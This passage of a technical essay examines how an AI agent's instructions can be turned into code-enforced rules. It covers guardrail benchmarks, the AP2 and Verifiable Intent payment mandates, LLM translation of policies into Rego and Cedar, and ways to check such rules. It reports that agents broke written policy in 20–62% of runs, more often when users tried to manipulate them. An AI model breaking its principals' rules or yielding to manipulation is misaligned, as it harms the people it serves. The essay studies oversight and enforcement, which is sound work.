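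Information-flow control restricts what happens to data after the agent reads them. A system can label the passport number and allow it to reach only the airline, which prevents many misuses without establishing why the agent read it. But a language model mixes everything it reads, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that the only safe assumption at present is that a model's output carries the labels of all its inputs. After a few steps, everything the agent writes may carry every label, and the rules would then treat all of it the same way. Exceptions can release particular data for particular uses, but someone has to decide when an exception is justified.

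A governance system can check whether an action is consistent with a purpose, and more context makes that check more precise, but the system cannot infer the purpose from the request.

### How much of a policy can become code

These limits matter less if they affect only a small part of real policies. Hong and colleagues tested this on agents from three benchmarks: an airline agent (τ²-Bench), an in-car voice assistant (CAR-bench) and a medical-records assistant (MedAgentBench). For the first two, they treated each sentence of the published policy as a possible requirement. The medical benchmark had no safety policy, so they used language models to generate one.

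They then considered six types of "symbolic guardrail", by which they mean a check that code performs without a model's judgement. These were tests on the contents of a tool call, fixed formats for the agent's output, temporal logic, information-flow control, required user confirmation and prewritten responses.

At least one of these could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements, or 74%. The share was 42 of 51 for the airline agent, 17 of 18 for the car assistant and 34 of 57 for the medical assistant. Without the medical policy, which was written by a model, the combined figure is 86%. Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93. For example, the airline's policy forbids cancelling a flight that the customer has already taken. The benchmark had left that rule to the model, but a few lines of code in the cancellation tool can enforce it.

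The requirements that code could not enforce fell into four groups: rules about tone, such as remaining neutral with a patient; rules against making up information; rules that prescribe steps in a conversation; and rules that depend on common-sense judgement. For example, one airline rule says not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, so someone has to judge what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest this rule could be replaced by one that blocks the compensation tools until the customer's response exactly matches the word "compensation". They call this version weaker but more precise. It is also far too strict, because the tools would stay blocked for a customer who explicitly asks by writing "I want compensation for the delay".

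They then measured how the enforceable rules affected the agents' work. Every agent had the full policy in its prompt, and some also had the code checks.

| Benchmark and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule without checks | Task success without checks | Task success with checks | p-value for task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% | 0.18 |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% | 1.00 |
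| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% | under 0.01 |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% | under 0.01 |

Task success did not fall in any of these comparisons. The airline improvements could easily be chance, and the one for GPT-5 is a single task out of 50. In MedAgentBench, the agent with checks also did slightly better than one with the benchmark's original, more general tools (67% against 64%), but that difference could be chance too. The checks seem to have done no measurable harm and to have sometimes helped. Based on reading the logs, Hong and colleagues suggest that this is because a blocked action returns an error message that explains the problem, and the agent then often finds a permitted way to finish the task.

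With the checks in place, no run broke an enforceable rule, but this follows from the design, because the code that had counted violations now blocked them. The 20% to 52% figures are more informative because they show how often models broke written rules when nothing else enforced them. The rate rose to 62% on a separate set of medical tasks in which the user tried to manipulate the agent. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o, so newer models may do better too.

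The 74% is a share of requirements already written down, so it doesn't measure how much of a principal's intent could be expressed in code. It also comes from agents with a fixed job. Hong and colleagues argue that such agents are naturally suited to hard rules, because people can list the tools and typical mistakes in advance. None of the general-purpose agents in their 80 benchmarks had a checkable policy that applied across tasks.

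For the travel agent, this suggests using different forms for different parts of the record. The employer's $200 limit applies to every trip, so it is worth a programmer's time to write it in Cedar or Rego. The meeting time applies to only one trip. Hong and colleagues recommend neither of the two ways they see to formalise such one-off limits, because a model may get the rule wrong and few users will write it in formal notation themselves. A typed mandate is a compromise, because a programmer writes the check once and each user only supplies the values.

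### From "cool red shoes" to product codes

Payment protocols have used more than one form of this compromise. An early version of AP2 kept the user's own words. Its sample "intent mandate" has a free-text field that reads "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size". Other fields require the purchase to be refundable and set an expiry time. The fields for merchants and product codes are empty, and the user does not have to confirm the shopping cart.

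Software can check the refund terms and the expiry time, but it can check "cool", "red" or "my size" only by using a model. A sample cart in the same document lists "Cool Shoes Max" for $120, with no colour or size. Someone comparing the mandate with the cart after a complaint could not tell whether the user received red shoes.

The current version, 0.2, has two mandates. The Checkout Mandate goes to the merchant and covers what the agent may buy. The Payment Mandate goes to the companies that handle the money and covers limits such as the budget. If the user will be away during the purchase, they first approve an "open" mandate with limits, and the agent later produces a "closed" mandate for one specific purchase. Ordinary code, not a model, must verify that the purchase fits the limits.

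AP2's two checkout constraints, which cover merchants and items, have no place for a description in the user's words or for a refundability requirement, although the early mandate could require refundability. That is a loss for a traveller whose vendor keeps moving the meeting. However, AP2 lets developers define new constraints if they supply a name, a data format and a method for evaluating them, so an airline could add one for refundable fares or arrival times.

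A product code replaces the description. In one sample, the code identifies a gold sneaker in women's size 9, and the merchant must reject a purchase whose code isn't on the list. Colour and size now affect the outcome, which is a clear improvement on the free-text field. But AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* leaves the shopping agent to translate the user's wish into the right code. The agent assembles the mandates after it has determined what the user wants, and the specification treats how it determines this as out of scope. The protocol's checks begin only after the agent has finished this translation.

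AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes two safeguards for that step. Before the user leaves, the agent must state its interpretation of what to buy, and the user must approve it. A merchant that is unsure whether it can meet the request may also call the user back. In one example, the user requests two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The quantity and budget fit into fields, but "close to the main stage" has to be expressed as a list of acceptable seats, and the agent may not have the seat codes before the tickets go on sale.

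Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification, keeps the product description but does not enforce it. Software verifies the amount, payee and merchant when the agent makes the purchase, while the product name, brand, colour and size are only informational. The limits that the user signs also include allowed items, but the draft does not list these among its machine-enforceable limits. If the user signed for red shoes and the agent buys blue ones, the record may help in a dispute, but the colour field will not stop the sale.

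### What a signature proves

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed this exact text and that nobody has altered it since, which is useful when an agent, a merchant and a bank disagree about what happened. The *AP2 Mandates Extension*, which connects AP2 to the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) for online shopping, uses the merchant's signature to prove the price and items, and the signed mandates to prove that the user authorised that specific checkout. According to PPC Land's *Mastercard and Google's new trust layer could reshape how AI buys*, Mastercard describes Verifiable Intent as a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised.

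AP2's specification makes a similarly cautious claim, that verified mandates are evidence of what the user and the other parties saw. Its documentation uses the stronger phrase "non-repudiable proof of intent". If the agent misreads a request for red shoes and shows the user the code for an orange pair, a hurried user may approve it. The signature then proves that the user authorised orange shoes, and it may make the mistake harder to contest.

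The key may not belong to the user, because AP2 also allows a trusted agent provider to sign with its own key after the user consents in the provider's app. The signature then proves that the provider vouched for the user's consent.

A signature on one purchase also cannot show that there was no second purchase. AP2 forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, so that it cannot use one approval to buy several things. A merchant that sees only its own sale cannot enforce this rule about the order of events, and relying on the agent to obey would be unwise because AP2 treats it as a potential attacker. A payment network that sees both purchases is better placed to catch the second.

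Another gap is conditions outside the transaction. According to an IETF Internet-Draft, Verifiable Intent's existing constraints cover the transaction itself, such as the item, the buyer and the amount, but not circumstances at the time of purchase, such as whether a venue is open. Under these constraints, a mandate for the travel request would stay valid for up to 30 days in Verifiable Intent's autonomous mode, even if the vendor cancelled the meeting. The draft proposes a new family of constraints to cover circumstances at the time of purchase.

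## Translating the record into rules

Once a company has chosen Cedar or Rego for its travel limits, a programmer can write the rules by hand, but researchers have also tried having a language model write them. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a system that turns English sentences into Rego in five steps. It splits the text into single rules, extracts the parts of each rule, fits them to the organisation's vocabulary, generates code and repairs it. Most steps work from the previous step's output, so a word lost early is rarely recovered.

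### Splitting the text

The system first decides which sentences are rules. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy require a rule to identify a subject, an action and a resource, and to either allow or forbid the action. It may also include conditions or a purpose. The model then replaces pronouns with the nouns they refer to and splits compound sentences. For example, a sentence that lets nurses read prescriptions but bars them from editing any becomes two rules that both name the nurses, one permitting the reading and one forbidding the edits.

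In the travel record, "Arrive before the meeting starts; ask if the time is missing" specifies no subject or resource, so the system would probably discard it. Someone could rewrite it to fit the definition as "The agent may hold a fare on a flight that lands before the meeting starts", but this replaces arriving with landing and omits the instruction to ask.

### Extracting the parts

Next, a model fills in six fields for each rule: decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose. For example, another entry in the travel record is "Act alone if the trip is domestic, in the same cabin and at most 200 dearer."

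| Field | Value | In this sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Allow | Yes |
| Subject | The travel agent | No |
| Action | Hold a fare | No |
| Resource | A flight | No |
| Condition | Domestic, same cabin, at most 200 dearer | Yes |
| Purpose | Reach the meeting that the vendor moved | No |

The other four values come from elsewhere in the record, so a system that reads one sentence at a time has to guess them or give up.

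Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy found that models often drop a condition without any warning, especially a short qualifier such as "for their team". The resulting rule looks complete:

```
# Policy: Managers may approve travel requests for their team.

allow if {                          # before: any manager, any trip
  input.subject.role == "manager"
  input.action == "approve"
  input.resource.type == "travel_request"
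}

allow if {                          # after: only the manager's own team
  input.subject.role == "manager"
  input.action == "approve"
  input.resource.type == "travel_request"
  input.resource.team == input.subject.team
}
```

Models also tend to replace a particular person with everyone who has the same job:

```
# Policy: The assigned nurse may read a patient's chart.

allow if {                          # before: every nurse in the hospital
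  input.subject.role == "nurse"
  input.action == "read"
  input.resource.type == "chart"
}

allow if {                          # after: only this patient's nurse
  input.subject.id == input.resource.assigned_nurse
  input.action == "read"
  input.resource.type == "chart"
}
```

Both faulty rules are too loose because each omits a relation between two things. Being the assigned nurse, unlike being a nurse, depends on the patient as well as the person. Similarly, "same cabin" compares the new flight with the old booking. A model that sees an economy booking might write `cabin == "economy"`, which works for this trip but fails when the next traveller flies business class.

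The system also merges similar rules before it writes any code. "Nurses and doctors may view lab results, prescriptions, and appointments" yields six combinations of role and record, which the system combines into one rule with two lists. This merge is safe because the sentence allows all six. But merging "nurses may view lab results" with "doctors may view prescriptions" in the same way would also let nurses view prescriptions and doctors view lab results, which neither rule allows.

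### Fitting the parts to a schema

A schema lists the fields and values that the organisation's software recognises. If the system cannot identify a subject, action or resource, it stops and reports what is missing to the administrator. The system also includes the schema in the prompt that generates the code. This should prevent the model from using undeclared fields, such as `input.user.department`, that the organisation's software never supplies.

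The restriction applies even when the policy implies such a field. Suppose a policy allows the finance department to read invoices, but the schema has no field for departments. The rule then cannot limit access by department. The safe response would be to stop and ask the administrator to add the field, but the stop that Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy describe is for missing subjects, actions and resources. The department condition could therefore be left out, which could let everyone who can use the system read the invoices.

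It is unclear how much the schema helped in the researchers' own tests. Among the rules they compared directly, the model invented no fields with or without the schema.

### Generating the code

A prohibition can compile and still forbid nothing:

```
# Policy: Interns may not book flights.

default allow := false              # before: this line and nothing else

deny if {                           # after
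  input.subject.role == "intern"
  input.action == "book_flight"
}
```

The first version refuses any request that no other rule allows, but it doesn't override a rule that allows one. If the company also has a rule that employees may book flights, and interns count as employees, then interns can book flights. The second version creates an explicit denial, but the program that calls the policy engine must also give denials priority over permissions.

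The opposite mistake is to leave out `default allow := false`. Rego then returns no value for a request that matches no rule, and some software may treat that as permission.

Errors can also hide in the name of a resource. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, give an example for Amazon's cloud, where an asterisk stands for any text. An administrator wants developers to be able to read project files:

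```
"Resource": "project-*"             // before: also matches project-payroll/salaries.csv
"Resource": "project-data/*"        // after
```

In another example, a request about storage for logs and backups becomes a rule for any storage container with "log" or "backup" in its name, which would include one called "catalog".

### Repairing the code

The system compiles the generated code and runs a linter, a program that flags poor style and likely mistakes. It sends any errors or warnings back to the model for up to three rounds of corrections. This fixes broken code, but each of the faulty rules above can compile without errors or warnings.

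Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy therefore added two checks that compare the code with the original sentence. If the sentence contains a phrase such as "their own records", the code must compare the record's owner with the person asking. If it contains a word such as "pending", the code must test the record's status. These checks work only for the kinds of wording that somebody anticipated. Time limits such as "during business hours" and limits based on purpose have no check yet.

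The last step is to generate tests, and mistakes from earlier steps carry over into them. Suppose the extraction step has reduced "the assigned nurse" to "nurse". One test checks that a nurse can read the chart, and another checks that a receptionist can't. The rule passes both. No test covers a nurse assigned to a different patient, because the system writes its tests from material that no longer contains the word "assigned".

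The system can also adjust a test to suit the rule. It finds every condition in the generated code and adds any missing values to the test that should succeed. If the model has invented a condition, the test will satisfy it. A rule that is too tight can therefore pass for the same reason as one that is too loose. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to separate test generation from policy generation to reduce such shared errors. Other checks, such as translating the code back into English, work from the finished rule.

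Translating the same sentence twice may produce different results, as with the permission servers McGuinness describes, so approving one translation does not cover the next.

### How often the pipeline succeeds

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy compared their system, which used Claude, with a single Claude prompt for translating a policy into Rego. They used 372 English access-control statements from the ACRE dataset. They counted a rule as correct if it compiled, passed the linter, allowed a request it should allow and refused one it should refuse.

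| Measure | Single prompt | Staged system |
|---|---|---|
| Statements attempted, out of 372 | 77 | 206 |
| Correct, as a share of all 372 | 15.3% | 50.3% |
| Correct, as a share of the 77 that both attempted | 74.0% | 90.9% |
| Prohibitions with an active denial | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Ownership conditions kept | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Status conditions kept | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

The improvement from 15.3% to 50.3% comes mostly from statements for which the single prompt returned no usable code. The staged system produced about 187 correct rules and the single prompt about 57, and these statements account for 117 of the 130 additional rules. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy suggest that complex or ambiguous wording can cause this failure. A real user would probably ask again, but the single prompt got only one try in the comparison, while the staged system could correct its code three times. The comparison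 on the 77 shared statements is a better guide to translation quality, and the staged system's advantage there is much smaller.

The staged system also refused to translate 166 statements because it could not identify a subject, action or resource, even though the researchers had kept only statements for which the dataset listed all three. Refusing is safer than guessing, but it leaves 45% of the statements for someone else to translate.

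The results for prohibitions, ownership and status are encouraging, but they come from eight, five and nine statements respectively. They also partly follow from the design. The system inserts an ownership condition when it detects ownership wording, and the measure is whether such a condition is present. According to the paper's text, the safeguards reduced these failures to zero, but in its results one of the eight prohibitions still lacked an active denial.

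A rule counted as "correct" here may still not match what its author intended, as Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge. Some of the 50.3% may be too loose or too strict in ways that the tests cannot detect. Some of the rules that failed may express the policy accurately and only break a style rule. This affected the single prompt more, because 84.4% of its rules on the shared statements passed the linter, compared with 96.1% for the staged system.

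### An 88-rule medical policy in Cedar

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) translates a whole policy instead of single sentences. It uses Hong and colleagues' model-written policy for the medical-records agent. That policy contained 88 rules, 23 of which Hong and colleagues had coded by hand.

Mondl and colleagues gave the policy, the agent's instructions and the descriptions of its tools to Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote rules in Cedar. A program checked the drafts for syntax errors, unknown names, contradictions and rules that could never have any effect, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether they matched the original text. Both sent the problems they found back to Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.7 copy some restrictions from Hong and colleagues' server code, since nobody could have derived these from the policy alone.

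To test the result, they took recorded runs of the medical agent and replayed them through the policy engine. Many runs only looked up information, so the paper separately counts those in which the agent tried to write something to a patient's record, such as a measurement or a prescription. On ordinary tasks, the rules blocked nearly all of these:

| How the agent in the recording worked | Runs with an attempted write | Runs blocked |
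|---|---|---|
| Plain web requests | 89 | 89 (100%) |
| Purpose-built tools | 84 | 79 (94.0%) |
| Purpose-built tools and hand-written checks | 86 | 85 (98.8%) |

On tasks designed to manipulate the agent, the rules blocked all 99 runs with an attempted write.

These figures measure coverage, meaning how much of the agent's behaviour the rules reach, not whether the rules are right. A single Cedar rule that forbade every write would have scored 100% in every row. To tell faithful rules from overly strict ones, someone would have to review the blocked writes and decide which ones the policy's author would have accepted. That would be awkward here because the author was largely a language model. Mondl and colleagues say they evaluated coverage, not usefulness, and warn that developers may switch off protections that get in the way too often.

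Replaying old runs makes the block rate even harder to interpret. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before writing anything. The policy also requires this, so the rules may be faithful. In live use, a blocked agent could ask for confirmation and then complete the task, much as agents in Hong and colleagues' tests often recovered after a blocked action. A recorded agent cannot respond to a block, so its run counts as blocked even if asking for confirmation would have let it finish.

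The last row of the table is the most surprising. The Cedar rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs, even though those agents had already passed Hong and colleagues' hand-written checks, which included a confirmation step. Mondl and colleagues attribute this to their rules covering more of the policy. The block rates would also fit if the Cedar rules did not recognise confirmations that the earlier checks had accepted.

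### What changed on the way into Cedar

The published code is better evidence about translation than the block rates, because its comments often record what the policy required and what the rule does instead.

| What the policy asks | What the Cedar rule does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve only what is needed | Forbids requests for more than 50 records | Forty irrelevant records are fine, but sixty relevant ones are not |
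| Confirm whether a repeated entry is intended | Forbids a write that repeats an earlier one in the same run | A nurse cannot record the same blood pressure twice, even on purpose |
| Use patient data only for patient care | Forbids any stated purpose except the exact text "patient care" | A capital P leads to a refusal, while a false statement passes |
| Have the user confirm an allergy review before prescribing | Looks for words such as "allergy", "checked" or "reviewed" in the user's messages | "I have not reviewed her allergies" contains two of these ideas |

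The rule fired 139 times. The number 50 was added in the translation and isn't in the policy. According to a comment, legitimate requests in the recordings were usually for ten records or fewer, so 50 left plenty of room. That may be reasonable, but it was a decision about what "needed" means, and a hospital would want to know that someone had made it.

The ban on repeated entries has a different cause. The recordings had no way to show that a user had confirmed a duplicate, so the rule bans all duplicates, without the exception for confirmed ones. An earlier version of another rule had a similar flaw and blocked urgent orders even when the user had asked for one. The comments record that correction and several other rounds of revision, so it is not clear how much of the final code came straight from the automated pipeline.

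Four of the policy's eight sections have no Cedar rules, because they concern matters such as how the agent presents itself or discusses clinical reasoning. The comments also list requirements from the other sections that were not translated, including a ban on filling in missing details by assumption. This is a serious gap for an agent that writes prescriptions, but a rule that checks only the finished prescription cannot enforce the ban, because the prescription doesn't show which details the user supplied.

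Mondl and colleagues claim to cover substantially more of the policy than the 23 hand-written rules did, but they do not report how many of the 88 rules they covered. The code's comments list rules drawn from 17 numbered clauses. One clause can contain several requirements, so the claim may still be true, but a high block rate cannot establish it.

### Fifty-two programmers and one speed limit

People also change the meaning of rules when they turn them into code. In 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues presented *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, an experiment in which 52 programmers, working alone, each wrote a program to enforce speed limits. They all had the same data on one car's speed during an hour-long commute and the limits along its route. According to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the Oxford philosophy blog Practical Ethics, some programs issued no tickets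 and others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit.

The programmers had no trouble with the posted speed limit, but they disagreed about what the law did not specify, such as whether a series of readings above the limit is one offence or many. If a sensor takes one reading per second, a driver who is slightly too fast for two minutes could receive one ticket or 120. The programmers also had to decide how much tolerance to allow, because the car went over the limit on hills even when the driver had set the cruise control to the limit.

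Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) adds that the programmers were third-year computer science students who had two weeks for the task. The researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law", and some of those students found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. Other students received a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed. Neither account gives each group's ticket count, so it is hard to say how much the specification helped.

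The students had no legal training, and experienced programmers working with lawyers might have agreed more often. But a company's programmers may know just as little about its travel policy. They would face similar choices over the $200 limit, such as whether it allows two $150 changes to the same trip.

Even a translation that copies every word can change how a rule works. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, argue that legislators often assume some leniency, whereas a programmer must make every decision about context in advance. For example, a manager may have set the $200 limit knowing that the travel office would approve $205 for a good reason. A Cedar rule with a limit of exactly 200 would then match the written policy but be stricter than the manager intended.

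Administrators can also misjudge rules they wrote themselves. Vatsa and colleagues cite leaks of customer data at Dow Jones and Verizon, where the systems followed their configurations but the administrators were mistaken about what those configurations specified. Replacing the model with a human translator therefore does not guarantee accuracy. None of these experiments gave people and models the same policy to translate, so they do not show which would make fewer errors.

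### Is there any translation with less than 10% error?

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) review 38 studies on specifying and enforcing rules for agents and conclude that no study reports a semantic error rate below 10% in open-ended domains. A semantic error is a formal rule that is valid code but doesn't express the intended meaning.

The Planetarium benchmark tests how well models translate descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. GPT-4o produced valid code 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best model with special training reached 34.2%. Valid code is therefore weak evidence that a translation is correct. However, planning problems differ from access rules, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a current model would mistranslate a travel policy.

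The claim about 10% has a narrower basis. Dantas and colleagues cite only one study for it, which translated English into temporal logic by breaking complex requirements into simpler ones. When they repeated their search in September 2026, three reviewers agreed that 11 more papers met their criteria, including ten that were available during the original search but missed. They rate the certainty of seven of their nine main findings as "Very Low", the lowest rating on their scale.

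At least one study found an error rate below 10%, though in a narrow domain. Vatsa and colleagues asked models to explain 587 access policies for Amazon's cloud in English, then rebuild each policy from the explanation alone. They checked mathematically whether the original and rebuilt policies allowed exactly the same requests. The best model, Grok 3, succeeded for 93.7% of the policies, an error rate of 6.3%. Results varied widely, and one Claude model succeeded for only 36.0%, even though its explanations were almost as consistent as Grok 3's.

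This does not refute the survey's claim, because the task was much easier than translating what a principal wants. Each explanation described a policy that already existed in code, and the model had written the explanation itself. Nobody had left out the meeting time or used "arrive" to mean two different things. Even Grok 3 had trouble predicting what a policy would do, getting 67.9% of individual requests right when guessing would have given 50%.

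In an open-ended domain, a low error rate is hard to demonstrate as well as to achieve. Vatsa and colleagues could calculate 6.3% only because they had the original policies to compare against. A new travel request has no correct Cedar rule for comparison, and the traveller may not have decided yet whether a 1.50 p.m. landing is early enough. The lack of a published error rate below 10% for such domains is therefore partly due to a lack of measurements. It gives a company no reason to trust an unchecked translation, but it also doesn't show that today's models get more than one rule in ten wrong.

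## Checking the rules against what was meant

A company that has no correct rule to compare against can check its rules by asking the principal or by comparing them with something that ought to agree with them, such as a second translation.

### The principal as the only oracle

As Lahiri observed of software, the user is the only oracle, or source of right answers, for a specification. Anything else a checker could consult, such as the request, the record of intent or a list of tests, describes only part of what the principal wants, so a specification can agree with all of them and still be wrong.

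Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, reach the same conclusion about people who have a model write programs for them. They treat the user's intent as a set of acceptable programs, and point out that nobody can directly test whether a program belongs to it, because software has no access to the intent and the user can't read the programming language. They expect a specification based on a good description to be too loose, permitting everything in the set and some things outside it, because it leaves out unstated wishes. That is plausible for omissions, but a translator can also add limits nobody asked for, like the cap of 50 records in the Cedar medical policy, and these make a rule too tight.

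Checking can still work despite this argument, because a principal who could never write out the intended set can usually judge one action at a time. A few such judgements can limit how wrong a rule is likely to be. Suppose at least 10% of the actions that a rule permits are unacceptable. If an employer reviews 29 permitted actions chosen at random, the chance that all 29 are acceptable is at most 0.9²⁹, about 4.7%. An employer who accepts all 29 can therefore be about 95% confident that fewer than 10% of permitted actions are unacceptable. This assumes that the employer judges accurately, which Yan's results give some reason to doubt, and that future actions resemble the sample. The review could also easily miss a rare but disastrous action. Reviewing a similar sample of forbidden actions would show whether the rule forbids too much.

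Software can also find some errors without asking anyone. If two translations of the same request disagree about a flight, at least one of them is wrong about it. But both could be wrong even when they agree, so indirect checks like this can't prove that a specification is right.

### Altering a correct answer

Researchers often call a good specification "sound" and "complete", but they disagree on which word means what. For Lahiri, a specification is sound if it rejects nothing that the user would accept, and complete if it rejects wrong behaviour. Dai, Liu and colleagues swap the two meanings in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026). A rule that lets an agent book a flight landing after the meeting is incomplete in Lahiri's terms and unsound in theirs, so it is clearer to call the rule "too loose".

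Lahiri describes a test for both faults. The tester takes an input with its correct output and checks that the specification accepts the pair. The tester then changes the output to something wrong, which the specification should reject. The share of altered outputs it rejects shows how loose the specification is.

In Lahiri's example, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong". Here is how it handles some possible outputs for the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4]:

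| Output | Original specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3], the right answer | Accepts | Accepts |
| [2, 3, 4] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [ ], the empty list | Accepts | Rejects |

The original rejects two of the four wrong outputs, a score of 50%. It requires everything in the result to be a common element, but it doesn't require every common element to be in the result, so a program that always returned an empty list would pass. Replacing "only if" with "if and only if" fixes this. Across the evaluation, automated tests exposed three mislabelled specifications and two with copy-and-paste errors, all of which the human labellers had missed.

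Specifications that accept the right behaviour often accept wrong behaviour too. Dai and colleagues cite a study of Python specifications written by GPT-5. Of the specifications that raised no false alarms on a correct program, only 39.5% rejected every faulty version of that program.

For an access rule, the tester can alter the request instead. Suppose the traveller would accept a domestic flight that costs $150 more, is in the same cabin and lands at 1.50 p.m. The tester changes one detail of that request at a time, raising the extra cost to $250, switching the cabin to business class or moving the landing to 3.10 p.m. Each change should turn the permission into a refusal. If the business-class request still passes, the rule has lost its cabin condition. The same method would have exposed the rule that let managers approve trips for any team.

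The test finds only the faults someone thinks to imitate. Lahiri notes that the alterations have to resemble mistakes that people and models make. If nobody varies the airport, the test won't reveal that the rule permits a flight landing ninety minutes from the vendor's office. The tester also has to know which alterations matter. Moving the landing to 1.40 p.m. is harmless, but only the traveller can decide whether 2.30 p.m. is too late.

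### Asking where the readings diverge

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, looks for questions like the one about 2.30 p.m. to ask the user. It has a model write several candidate programs for the same request, then searches for inputs on which their outputs differ. It shows the user one of these inputs with a proposed output, and the user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined". Each approved output eliminates the programs that give a different one. Lahiri's question about whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2] came from this process.

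This saves the user's time because the system asks only about where the candidate rules differ. Suppose a model sees two ways to read each of three parts of the travel request. The flight might have to land any time before the meeting, or an hour before it. The agent might have to move only the outbound flight, or both flights. The $200 limit might cover the fare alone, or the fare plus the airline's change fee. That makes eight possible rules, but three questions, one about each part, are enough to pick one.

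In a study with 15 professional developers, participants correctly evaluated AI-generated code 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it. They also reported less mental effort with TiCoder, and most preferred using it. However, the study was small and used benchmark tasks, which have correct answers fixed in advance. Recognising such an answer is probably easier than deciding what one wants.

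The method can't find a mistake that every candidate shares. If all eight travel rules compare the landing time with the start of the meeting, none of the questions will be about the journey from the airport.

### Translating rules back into English

Back-translation turns a finished rule into an English sentence so that a person or a model can compare it with the original text. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) tested this in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, on rules for a US government access-control standard. They used a fixed template to put each rule into English, then had a language model judge whether the source sentence states that rule. They also gave the model the two preceding sentences so that it could work out who pronouns such as "he" refer to, but no reference answer.

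The researchers first inserted 650 errors of six kinds into existing policies, and the model caught 94.6% of them. It caught 86.7% of the wrong actions and every case in which a permission and a prohibition had been swapped. In 120 of the errors, the rule named a broader resource than the corresponding sentence did, such as a patient's whole record instead of an identifier. Checks of the policy's structure caught 9.2% of these, while the model caught 90.8%. The model wrongly flagged 2.3% of the correct permissions.

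The results on real mistakes are less reassuring. Habib and colleagues' system made errors on 31 of the 714 sentences it translated. The full check, which adds five simple tests in ordinary code, sent 75 sentences to a human reviewer and caught 26 of the 31 errors. Of the five it missed, three were rules that had lost a condition, one named the wrong object, and one was a list item whose permission appeared in an earlier sentence.

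Four of the 31 errors were lost conditions, and the check caught only one of them. None of the 650 inserted errors removed a condition, so the 94.6% figure does not measure this weakness. The weakness is serious because models often drop short qualifiers when they translate a policy, as Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy found.

The question put to the model may be part of the problem. Suppose the source sentence is "Managers may approve travel requests for their team" and the back-translated rule is "Managers may approve travel requests". A model asked whether the sentence states the rule could easily answer yes, even though the rule omits "for their team". It would help to compare in the other direction as well, by looking for the part of the rule that enforces each condition in the sentence. Habib and colleagues also conclude that catching these errors requires comparing conditions and names directly.

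Another possible explanation is that the model missed its own mistakes, since it both wrote and judged the rules. When Habib and colleagues used a judge from a different model family, it caught 24 errors, and the two judges together caught 27, so adding a second model helped only slightly. They also decided themselves which translations were wrong, with help from a language model, so the count of 31 is partly a matter of judgement.

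### Letting the principal correct the translation

The principal can notice what the source sentence left out, but a model that compares the rule with that sentence can't. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) describes a system in which the user reads the back-translation and either accepts it or explains in plain language what is wrong. If the user rejects it, the system tries again, up to a total of ten attempts. The user never sees the formulas, which are in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for describing how quantities such as speed may change over time.

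One user wanted a projector's blackout blind to stay closed for the next five minutes, but the first formula only required it to be closed at some point in that time. The mistake was easy to spot in the English version of the formula, and one correction fixed it. The component that writes the English is given only the formula. If it were also given the request, it might describe what the user wanted instead of what the formula requires.

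Ye and Yin tested the system on 500 requirements written by experts. The four strongest models got between 81.4% and 89.0% right on the first attempt. With feedback, between 98.0% and 99.2% were accepted within ten attempts, but language models stood in for the user. In a separate review, experts confirmed 629 of 634 accepted formulas, so acceptance was a good sign of correctness here. However, the simulated user had a clear account of the intended meaning, and an expert had already supplied any details the requirement left out, whereas a real traveller may not have decided on those details yet.

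The feedback works better when it is specific. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, the system reached 76.0% accuracy when the feedback explained the error, but 50.0% when the feedback was only an instruction to try again.

Careless approval can undo much of the benefit. Ye and Yin made the judge wrongly accept 10% of the time. With Qwen2.5-7B, the system then appeared to succeed on 92.0% of requirements, but its true accuracy fell from 76.0% to 62.5%. The strongest model in this test lost only 2.1 percentage points, because it produced fewer wrong formulas for the judge to accept.

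Ye and Yin also ran 280 sessions with real users, covering 40 requirements and seven models. Users accepted a formula in 202 sessions, including 154 of the 160 with the four strongest models. This shows that people can use the process and that it usually ends quickly with a good model. They don't report how many of the accepted formulas were correct, which matters more to a company that wants to rely on such approvals.

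### Writing the rule twice

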